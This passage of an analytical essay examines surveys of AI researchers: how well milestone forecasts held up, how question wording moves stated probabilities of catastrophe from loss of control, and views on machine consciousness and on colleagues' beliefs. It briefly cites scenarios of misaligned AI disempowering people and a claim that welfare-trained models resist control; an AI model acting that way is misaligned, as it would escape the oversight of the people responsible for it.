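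Bouchard's first complaint, about the scenarios themselves, is still unresolved. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected almost no progress had no better option than "slow". Murphy replied that the "best matching" wording covers such people, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard worries that the labels influence people by suggesting that this much progress is the least anyone should expect. The institute could test this by giving a random part of the panel an additional scenario with no progress.

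### Comparing the milestones with events

Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check than forecasts for HLMI. In 2023, respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

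One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues plotted it and wiring a house with the distant milestones, separately from those that respondents expected by the mid-2030s. An AI-aided proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came in November 2026, three years after the survey and at least about seven years before the date at which the combined forecast reached 50%.

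Two other forecasts were less pessimistic. Respondents thought AI had at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and fine-tune a language model without help. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both tasks are very probably feasible already.

Three tasks are a poor test of whether researchers were too cautious, and checking this early makes the test worse. If a forecast reaches 50% in 2028 or 2035, anything that happens by 2026 will look early, while we can't yet tell which tasks will be late. One early success also doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a small chance.

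Forecasts for dates that have already passed are a better test than the Riemann proof, because they can turn out too fast or too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd also judged his own March 2025 forecasts too slow. The comparison is evidence that experts are too cautious, although Todd didn't score ESPAI's respondents.

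AI Impacts could run the same kind of test on its own survey. The fitted curves already give a probability that AI will be able to do each of the 39 tasks by December 2026, so the team would only need independent judges to decide which tasks are now feasible. If the probabilities averaged 40%, for example, and the judges found that AI could do 30 of the 39, the respondents would have expected slower progress than actually occurred. The judges would have to exclude any tasks that AI could already do in October 2023, because a respondent who gave a future date for one of those was mistaken about what AI could do at the time. The survey may include such tasks because the team kept every task from 2016, whether or not AI had since become able to do it.

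## How wording changes the stated chance of catastrophe

Rewording ESPAI's questions about timelines moves the answer by decades. Its questions about catastrophe look much less sensitive to wording. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for a fourth, so AI Impacts calls the finding robust. But all four wordings asked for a percentage. In an experiment with college graduates, the median among those asked for odds was 750,000 times lower than among those asked for a percentage.

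### Four questions about the worst outcomes

In 2023, nearly everyone who took the survey answered both the question about HLMI's five long-run outcomes and one of the three versions of the extinction question. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What the question asked about | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
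| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about human extinction from losing control of AI drew higher answers than the question about extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the two means would occur by chance in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 round had the same two medians and a similar gap between the means.

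Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture. Some respondents may also have assumed the "inability to control" AI and estimated how likely a disaster would be once control was lost.

The median chance of catastrophe was 10% among people asked about loss of control but 5% among people asked about AI advances in general, even though the general question covers loss of control. This weakens AI Impacts' argument that if the median respondent sees a 5% chance within a hundred years, they must see at least a 5% chance with no time limit. The argument is logical, since random assignment makes the groups alike, but the same logic would put the median for AI advances in general at 10% or more. Because the answers don't follow that logic, the survey can't show whether 5% or 10% is closer to what respondents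 think.

People answering the question about HLMI's outcomes had to assume that HLMI will exist, which ought to raise the risk, but their mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with about 17% across the three extinction versions. Largely the same people answered both, so the gap must come from the questions, probably from their format. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes can only give more to the worst one by taking it from the others, while someone filling in a single box can type 20% without thinking about the alternatives. Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad", another of the five options.

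### Why the median stays at 5%

On the question about HLMI's outcomes, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably answered exactly 5%, since people tend to choose round numbers.

When the median falls inside such a large cluster of identical answers, it can stay the same while opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. The steady median is weak evidence of stable opinion, because a fairly large change would not have moved it, though it is often taken as a sign of stability.

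The loss-of-control wording doubled the median answer from 5% to 10%, but raised the share of people answering at least 10% only from 47% to 51%. Few people choose 6, 7, 8 or 9%, so a small shift in answers was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter pointed out that rounding probably bunches forecasts together, and that bunching narrows the confidence interval for the median even when opinions vary widely. A median of exactly 5% therefore doesn't show that respondents believe the chance is 5% rather than 4%, or that those who typed 5 meant anything more precise than "unlikely".

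### Extinction or something like it

AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the extinction question because it wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. So nobody can tell from an answer how much of it refers to extinction. A respondent who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 4% answers 5%, and so does one who gives extinction 5% and disempowerment 0%. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. It also warns that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind.

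The phrase doesn't make clear whether some outcomes count. Suppose AI systems run every government and company, people live comfortably, and nobody can take the decisions back. This is permanent, but respondents could disagree about whether it is as severe as extinction. Or suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Some respondents would say AI advances caused the extinction, and others would say the terrorist did.

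The 2023 survey offers slight evidence against the idea that disempowerment makes up most of the 5%. Respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios, including one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. That scenario ranked tenth for extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The comparison is rough because a reduced role is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment. Asking for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment would settle the question.

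### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most serious challenge to these numbers is an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, alongside the results of their forecasting tournament. They asked two groups of college graduates to estimate a very small risk. One group answered with a percentage, and its median was 5%. The other group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard describes the event as human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues describe it as existential risk from AI, but both report that the medians differed by almost six orders of magnitude.

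Someone who believes that a risk is 5% can easily write it as 1 in 20. The college graduates evidently had no definite number in mind. They may have thought only that extinction was very unlikely, and then picked an answer that seemed small on the scale they were given. An answer of 5 seems small on a percentage scale, but after an example of 1 in 300,000, an answer has to be far below 5% to seem small. The median answer was 50 times smaller than the example.

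The experiment tested the odds format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. One commenter on the institute's announcement expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another thought the examples mattered more and offered a small bet on it. They suggested showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

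The change in the median also doesn't show how many people would answer differently. Suppose 49 of every 100 people give at least 10% in either format, and the other 51 say 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. The median then falls by a factor of 750,000, although nearly half the people haven't changed their answers. If answers split like this, the median could also vary enormously between small samples, so the number of participants matters. Neither Bouchard nor Grace and colleagues give that number.

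### Could researchers' 5% mean almost nothing?

Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents say 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%. She argues that if someone's real estimate is 0.0001% and they feel they should enter a whole number, they would choose 0% or 1%. This is a good reply to the idea that people round up, but a weaker one to the idea that they had no number to round and picked 5% because it seemed low.

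Her argument from the spread of answers is stronger. Many respondents gave much more than 5%, and someone who typed 50% is unlikely to have meant one in a million. She also says it would be strange if many people's real estimates were above 10% and hardly anyone's were near 5%.

This protects some of ESPAI's results better than others. On the version about AI advances with no time limit, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If everyone else meant practically zero, the median would collapse, as it did in the experiment, but the 47% would not change. The mean would fall by less than three percentage points from 16.2%, provided that almost nobody answered between 5% and 10%. The median is more fragile here because it depends on what people meant by 5%, although it is usually the safer summary.

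Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, nobody has observed the effect again, and that AI researchers have more quantitative training than most people. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, similarly said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that most of the experts in the institute's tournament already had considered views and that superforecasters are comfortable with probabilities. Consistent with this, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views.

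But people who resist an opponent's arguments may still give a different answer in a new format. A commenter replied to the employee that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the odds format lowered experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, 5% would become 1 in 200,000. The point about considered views also applies less well to ESPAI, where only a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Training in mathematics probably helps people convert 5% into 1 in 20, but it can't give them an opinion about extinction.

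If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, Grace expects that people who had thought more about those impacts would have come across such examples and would give lower numbers. Their median on the extinction questions was instead higher than that of people who had thought less (9% against 5%), and both groups had a median of 5% on the question about HLMI's outcomes. This is evidence that reflection doesn't usually lower an estimate from 5% to one in a million. The evidence is weaker because some people think a lot about AI risk when they are already worried, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher can also think about AI for years without comparing its dangers to rare events such as lightning strikes.

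Her arguments make it unlikely that most of the high answers are an illusion, but they don't establish how many people who typed 5% would choose 1 in 20 if asked for odds. AI Impacts could find out by giving a few hundred randomly chosen respondents the odds version without examples and a few hundred others the percentage version with examples.

### What other teams found

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. Different wording can't easily explain this result, because the survey's outcome categories had the same labels as ESPAI's, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It also recruited authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds.

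The medians of 2% and 5% may reflect nearly the same opinions, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 52% of one sample and 48% of another give at least 5%, the first median can be 5% and the second 2%. With 524 people in the 2019 survey, chance alone could produce that four-point gap. Still, a median of 2% means that at most half of those respondents gave 5% or more, so not every survey supports the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

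The NLP Community Metasurvey asked people whether they agreed that it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It didn't ask for a probability. Of the 327 respondents in the target group, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

The share of researchers who agree that a catastrophe is plausible can't be turned into a probability, because people differ in how likely something must be before they call it plausible. One researcher might put the chance at 0.5% and agree, since nothing rules it out. Another might put it at 5% and disagree, because to them "plausible" means something they half expect. The word "could" makes the threshold even less clear. Fewer than half agreed, so if everyone used the same threshold, the median researcher's probability would be below it, but nobody knows what that threshold is.

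Comparing the NLP result with ESPAI's doesn't establish the threshold for "plausible" either, because the two surveys reached different researchers and described different events. In the ESPAI round that opened in June 2022, as the NLP survey was ending, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the samples and events had matched, the results would suggest that "plausible" means somewhat more than 10%. The NLP question is broader because a nuclear-scale catastrophe need not threaten humanity's survival. However, its reference to "decisions made by AI" might exclude a person who uses AI to build a weapon.

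A question without numbers can also make the same opinions look much more optimistic. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Generation Lab, which asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. A similar share of ESPAI respondents, 68%, were optimistic that year, but nearly half of those optimists also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which a question about optimism alone would not have shown.

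When a survey changes both the wording and the audience, it can't isolate the effect of the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's question about AI advances. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times ESPAI's. The adapted question offered ranges instead of an empty box and added a remark about AI being "unimpeded". But the audience was also self-selected, which is probably the main reason for the gap, and more than two years had passed since ESPAI's 2023 round.

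A newer ESPAI result would help separate changes of opinion from changes of wording. In a July forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys that had found a similar 5% figure, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later, she wrote on AI Impacts' blog that the median for extinction or similar outcomes had always been at least 5%, but the figures she listed stopped at 2023. Even if the 2024 median was also 5%, opinion could have changed a lot.

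### Which claims survive

The claim that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously survives every change of wording that anyone has tried on them. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, and 36% of the language-processing researchers called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. (Whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't is a separate problem.)

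ESPAI also measured concern with a question that didn't require respondents to come up with a small probability. In 2023, it showed 1,322 respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 5% said it wasn't a real problem. Reading the argument just before judging it may have made respondents more favorable to it, and they could consider the problem important without believing it threatens extinction.

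In the same survey, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. Half of the respondents saw a definition of this research that included work on biased AI systems as an example, and half saw one that did not, but their answers did not detectably differ. The examples in both definitions ranged from long-term existential risks to making algorithms easier to interpret, so this majority includes people with quite different worries.

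The claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance is less secure. It holds for all four of ESPAI's 2023 questions but not for the 2019 survey, and it relies on people who typed 5% having meant roughly that. The exact median is even less secure, because it has been 2%, 5% or 10% depending on the survey and the question. ESPAI's answers can't support a separate figure for literal extinction, because no question covered extinction alone. They also can't show that researchers consider loss of control more dangerous than AI in general, even though the median is 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general.

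## What researchers mean when they answer questions about machine consciousness

The median researcher gives AI with subjective experience a 25% chance of existing by 2034. That estimate depends on what the researcher expects from the technology, what they think minds are, and how they interpret the question's wording. Researchers will eventually find out, at least roughly, whether their forecasts of human-level AI were right, but they may never find out whether their forecasts of conscious AI were, because a system could talk about its pain and feel nothing, or feel something and give no sign of it.

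### The definition and the answers

The May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues compared AI authors from ESPAI's list with US adults. The team recruited 838 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Twelve failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions and one left early, so the results cover 825 US adults.

The survey began with questions about what words like "consciousness" require and when AI might have each of eight mental capacities. Respondents saw the full definition of subjective experience, which mentions pleasure and pain, only after answering these questions. They could then reread it by moving the cursor over the term, but no question tested whether they had understood it. The public had only an attention check, which required them to pick 2021 from a list of years, and the researchers had no check.

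About half the respondents then gave the probability that such a system exists in each of three years:

| Year | Researchers' median | Middle half of researchers | Public's median | Middle half of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 0% to 10% | 5% | 0% to 25% |
| 2034 | 25% | 5% to 60% | 30% | 6.5% to 60% |
| 2100 | 70% | 30% to 95% | 60% | 24% to 95% |

These answers were at least coherent. The researchers who saw this version gave a mean probability of 61% that AI will have subjective experience by 2100 and about 27% that it never will, leaving about 12% for after 2100.

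The researchers' answers look a lot like the public's. The other half of the respondents gave dates instead of probabilities, and the median date for a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience was 2050 among both researchers and the public. If knowing how AI works helped much with this question, the researchers' answers would probably differ more from the public's, so they may have been relying mostly on the same intuitions about minds as everyone else. The two groups did differ on the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, with a median of 10% among researchers and 25% among the public.

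### Do 17% think it has already happened?

Before they saw the full definition, respondents picked the earliest year in which an AI system would be more than 50% likely to have subjective experience. They could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". About 17% of researchers and 18% of the public chose 2024.

This seems to conflict with the researchers' median of 1% for 2024, but both figures can be right, because a median doesn't show whether a minority gave much higher answers. The mean of those answers, 12.5%, is consistent with such a minority. If 17% of researchers gave answers averaging 60%, they would contribute about ten percentage points to the mean, and everyone else would have to average just under 3%.

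Still, 17% may overstate the share of believers, because researchers' answers about 2034 seem inconsistent. Another 42% chose that year, so 59% apparently thought AI more likely than not to have subjective experience by then. Yet at least half of the researchers who later gave probabilities put the chance for 2034 at 25% or less, and at least half of those who gave dates expected the chance to reach 50% in 2050 or later.

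People probably chose the nearest year on offer. Someone who expected conscious AI in 2050 should strictly have picked "2100 or later", but 2034 is closer. If everyone rounded this way, any date before 2067 would have become 2034 or 2024. Between half and three-quarters of the dates that researchers later gave were before 2067. Rounding would also turn 2027 into 2024, so some of the 17% may have meant "very soon" rather than "already". Others may have become more doubtful after reading a definition that mentioned pain. Dreksler and colleagues could check by counting the researchers who gave 2024 itself a probability above 50%.

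The 25% for 2034 also depends on the format of the question. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, which allows a comparison between people who gave probabilities and people who gave dates. On these curves, the median chance by 2034 was 30% among researchers who gave probabilities and about 12% among those who gave dates. The 30% is slightly above the raw 25%, probably because the team dropped people whose answers no curve could match. The medians were almost equal for 2050, at 49% and 50%, but for 2100 the group that gave dates was higher, at 90% compared with 71%.

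The team found no effect of question format, and the dates given for a 50% chance show none. But the estimated chance of conscious AI within ten years is more than twice as high in one version as in the other. People who gave dates had no "never" option, which probably explains their high figure for 2100.

### Conscious, sentient, aware

Philosophers usually define consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, and sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many AI researchers evidently use the words differently. Dreksler and colleagues gave each respondent one word and a list of eight capacities, and asked which of them something must have for the word to apply. Only 53% of the researchers given "consciousness" ticked subjective experience, while 79% ticked self-awareness. Of those given "sentience", 40% ticked the ability to feel good or bad states.

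The team suggests that respondents may have had other concepts in mind, found the short definitions unclear, or skimmed them. Some may also have left subjective experience unticked because they thought another item covered it. Whatever the reason, a survey that asked only when AI will be conscious would collect many answers about self-awareness. Those answers would probably be more skeptical, since only 8% of researchers chose 2024 as the year when AI would more likely than not be self-aware, half the share who chose it for subjective experience.

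Readers may take "aware" to mean more than researchers intended. About 41% of researchers thought AI in 2024 was more likely than not capable of "perceiving and being aware of the world". A headline could truthfully report that two in five AI researchers think AI is already aware, and most readers would take this to mean it has an inner life. Many of the 41% can't have meant that, because only 17% said the same about subjective experience. They may have been thinking of a system that detects a pedestrian and brakes.

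Researchers gave lower probabilities when asked about suffering than when asked about subjective experience. Near the end of the survey, 254 researchers answered questions about AI that can experience pain and suffering. Their median probability was 0% for 2024 and 40% for 2100, compared with 1% and 70% for subjective experience. A gap makes sense, since a system might see colors without being able to suffer. However, 33% said suffering AI could never become a reality, while only 21% of researchers had earlier said that AI would "never" be more likely than not to have positive or negative experiences. These figures seem inconsistent, because anyone who thinks something is impossible must also think it will never become likely. An AI that feels only pleasure would reconcile them, but few respondents can have had that in mind. It is more likely that the word "suffering" made people more skeptical.

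Researchers disagree about whether a machine can "understand", even when the question isn't about feelings. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. For a model that also learns from sources such as images and sensors, 67% agreed. Two researchers who expect the same performance from a text-only model could still answer differently, because one thinks understanding means using words correctly and the other thinks words have to be connected to things in the world. The increase suggests that at least one respondent in six cared about that connection. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "non-trivial". And since a model might understand a sentence without feeling anything, the 51% is not a count of people who believe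 in machine minds.

### No event will settle it

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that people build an AI system with subjective experience in the coming decades, and to estimate the chance that anyone could tell. The median was 60% in both groups, and the middle half of researchers ranged from 30% to 80%. The typical researcher therefore saw a 40% chance that people could not recognize such a system. If they can't, forecasts about conscious AI may never be scored, so forecasters can't learn from their record and others can't use it to decide whom to trust. People might just as easily make the opposite mistake, which the question didn't cover, and see experience in a system that has none.

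Impressive behavior wouldn't persuade most researchers either. The team listed thirteen achievements, including writing a bestseller, developing a major scientific theory and sentencing people fairly, and asked which ones AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. No item was chosen by a majority of researchers. Working as a therapist came closest, chosen by 43% of researchers and 68% of the public.

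In their answers for 2024, researchers disagreed about whether any existing AI system had subjective experience. Of those who gave probabilities, a quarter put the chance at 10% or more, while at least another quarter put it at zero. More than half of the researchers used AI systems like ChatGPT at least once a day. Better forecasting of AI progress wouldn't have resolved their disagreement, because it was about systems that already existed.

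Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that computers can have experiences, and thinks that, if they can, there is a 28% chance that someone will build such a system by 2034. Another is only 30% sure that they can, but thinks that, if so, the chance is 83%. Asked how likely such a system is by 2034, both answer 25%. If rapid progress in AI then led them to raise the 28% and the 83% to 95%, the first should answer about 86% and the second about 29%. AI has improved enormously since the survey was conducted in May 2024, but nobody can tell from the published medians how much the answers should have changed.

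Researchers who use AI more often seem to expect conscious AI sooner. Those who used AI systems more than once a day gave a median date of 2043 for a 50% chance of conscious AI, compared with 2050 for those who used them about once a week. The 27 who had tried them once or twice and stopped gave 2088. Talking to a chatbot may make it seem more like a mind, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may expect all AI advances sooner. The team describes this analysis as exploratory.

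In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They helpfully asked about possibility and creation separately. The median probability was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that anyone will ever create one. Even so, some respondents had trouble with the question, commenting that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature, or that there may be no fact of the matter.

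In their comments, respondents most often mentioned a catastrophe as the obstacle that would prevent people from creating digital minds. A respondent who thinks AI might cause human extinction by 2060 should therefore give a lower probability of conscious AI by 2100, even if they are certain that computers can be conscious. As a result, growing worry about extinction could look like more skepticism about machine minds.

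Another participant suggested that people may be changing their criteria for digital minds. Before large language models, this participant said, people expected digital minds to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and now they expect the reverse. Researchers may have learned that AI can be capable without being conscious more easily than they had thought, or they may decide, whenever AI achieves something, that consciousness must require something else. A survey that tracked the median predicted date over many years couldn't distinguish these explanations.

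### Whose opinion should count?

AI researchers don't regard this as a question for AI researchers alone. Asked whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, 77% of them called that of technical AI experts very or extremely important, but 75% said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists, and 58% of philosophers who study the mind. (Only 34% gave that much weight to what the AI says about itself.)

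Surveys of specialists have asked different questions. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned toward it. For future systems, 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that they could be conscious, 27% rejected or leaned against it, and about a third did neither. Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed experts from several disciplines at a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019, and two-thirds thought that present or future machines could be conscious.

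The gap between the philosophers' 3% and the AI researchers' 17% doesn't necessarily mean that people who build AI are more easily impressed by it, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and some of the 17% may be due to rounding. The specialists' answers about future machines can't be compared with the researchers' 25% or 70%, because a philosopher can be sure that a conscious machine is possible and still doubt that anyone will build one this century.

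Caviola and Saad did ask for probabilities by date, so their results are the closest match:

| | Dreksler and colleagues | Caviola and Saad |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | May 2024 | February and March 2025 |
| Who answered | 582 authors from a random part of ESPAI's list | 67 people recruited through research groups, networks and contacts |
| What counts | Any AI system with subjective experience | Any computer system, including a simulated brain, with subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare |
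| Already exists | 1% | 4.5% |
| Next decade or so | 25% by 2034 | 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| 50% likely by | 2050 | 2050 |
| By 2100 | 70% | 65% |

The medians are remarkably close, but the two groups were answering different questions. A chatbot with some faint flicker of experience would count for Dreksler and colleagues. It wouldn't count for Caviola and Saad, who required that a system's life could go about as well or as badly for it as a human's can. Their group gave similar numbers for a much more demanding event, so it would probably have given higher numbers than the AI authors on the easier question. (Including simulated brains works the other way, but respondents mostly expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.)

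This greater confidence may come from knowledge or from how the sample was selected. Eighteen of the 67 were researchers on digital minds, and Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The differences within the group are consistent with this. For 2040, the digital-minds researchers gave a median of 50.5%, the twenty philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics gave 35%, and the seven professional forecasters gave 15%. Seven people are too few to show what forecasters think, but a different mix of respondents would clearly have produced a different overall estimate.

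The most useful missing comparison is with a large random sample of neuroscientists and philosophers of mind, asked exactly the same questions as the AI authors. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying such specialists. If the specialists agreed with the AI authors, it would matter less which profession a survey covers, but if they gave half the probability, writers would need to be much more careful with the phrase "AI researchers expect".

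### Do researchers keep quiet?

In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed his claim, which might well have discouraged a researcher who half agreed with him from speaking up. But the case is weak evidence that companies punish the belief itself, because Google said he had broken its data security rules. Four months before Lemoine's claim became public, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious", and he kept his job.

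Since then, some companies have come to take the subject more seriously, and disagreement between companies has grown. Anthropic has begun assessing the welfare of its models. In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, though it has said that it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Suleyman thinks that models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's December report, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

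Pressure could therefore make an employee of one company hesitate to say that a model might feel something, and an employee of another hesitate to call the idea nonsense. This should affect anonymous surveys less than public debate, and Dreksler and colleagues promised anonymity to the researchers they surveyed. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing what the same researchers say about machine consciousness in public and in private.

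An indirect way to test whether fear of ridicule keeps believers quiet is to ask researchers what their colleagues think. If it does, researchers would tend to guess that their colleagues are more skeptical than they really are. Dreksler and colleagues found the opposite among researchers who had given probabilities, who guessed a median of 50% for their colleagues' typical answer about 2034, twice the actual 25%. Those who had given dates guessed a median between 2049 and 2050, almost exactly their colleagues' actual answer of 2050.

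The guess of 50% may not mean much, because people who have no idea what others think often type 50, which they can't do when the question asks for a year. The median was also exactly 50% when researchers guessed the public's answer and when the public guessed the researchers'. The result therefore doesn't prove that researchers think belief in conscious machines is widespread in their field, but it does count against the idea that many AI authors expect conscious machines soon and wrongly think they are alone.

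In the smaller survey by Caviola and Saad, the eighteen experts on AI research and policy underestimated their own group's answers. On average they expected the group's median for 2040 to be 32%, and it was 50%. The digital-minds researchers also guessed low, but by an amount that could easily be chance. The philosophers and scientists were nearly right, and the few forecasters guessed much too high. Caviola and Saad mention social or professional pressure as one possible reason for the low guesses. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with unusually early dates, and that participants didn't allow for this when they guessed. The second explanation seems more likely, because participants may have guessed correctly about AI experts in general and wrongly only about those who agreed to take a survey on digital minds.

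## Whether researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe

AI researchers who think a survey result must be wrong are usually comparing it with what their colleagues say. That is a good check only if researchers know what their colleagues think. Their mistakes might cancel out across the field, or most researchers might be wrong in the same direction.

### Personal errors and shared errors

In false consensus, people's guesses about what others believe are related to their own views, while in pluralistic ignorance the group's average guess is wrong. A group can show both at once, as Miller explains in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Miller adds that a group in pluralistic ignorance is confidently mistaken about where it stands, not merely unsure.

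Suppose 40% of the researchers in a field hold some view, and each researcher chooses half of their contacts for agreeing with them about it and meets the other half at random. Then 70% of a holder's contacts share the view, 50% by selection and 20% by chance. Among the contacts of someone who doesn't hold the view, only the 20% met by chance hold it. If everyone assumes the field resembles their contacts, holders guess 70% and the others guess 20%. The average guess is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which is correct, although nobody guessed 40%.

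The errors cancel because researchers who hold the view make up 40% of the names across all contact lists, however those names are distributed. If researchers had more contacts who shared their view, the two groups' guesses would be further apart, but the average would not change.

Now suppose that holders mention their view half as often as others mention theirs, and that everyone judges the field by what they hear. A holder with 70 like-minded contacts out of 100 hears from the equivalent of 35 of them and from all 30 of the others, and guesses 54%. A non-holder with 20 holders among 100 contacts hears from the equivalent of 10 of them and from all 80 of the others, and guesses 11%. The average guess falls to 28%.

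| Contacts | How often holders speak | Holders guess | Others guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | As often as others | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Half chosen for agreement | As often as others | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All random | Half as often | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half chosen for agreement | Half as often | 54% | 11% | 28% |
| Half chosen for agreement | Twice as often | 82% | 33% | 53% |

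Homophily, the tendency to associate with like-minded people, slightly reduces the shared error here, from 15 points to 12, because people who hold the view still hear from one another. So it is no evidence that the field as a whole misjudges what its members believe when worried and unworried researchers move in different circles, since that misjudgment requires one view to be more audible than the other.

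According to Miller, the most visible members of a group tend to be those who most strongly show the traits that distinguish it from other groups. In a 1972 study at Vassar, a US college with a liberal reputation, students thought their peers were more liberal than they were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were the most vocal. Prison guards with hardline views also tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, which led other guards to think those views were more common than they were. Both misperceptions could arise because one side was more eager to speak, even if nobody was afraid to.

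### What language researchers guessed about one another

The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 is the broadest test of whether AI researchers know their colleagues' views. Michael and colleagues targeted the 6,323 people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them took part. Respondents gave their own opinion of 32 statements and, after each group of statements, guessed what percentage of the target population would agree with each one. They chose from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the team counted each choice as its midpoint.

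The table lists the six statements with some of the largest gaps, followed by the four about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks.

| Statement | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other sciences | 53% | 82% |
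| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 64% | 86% |
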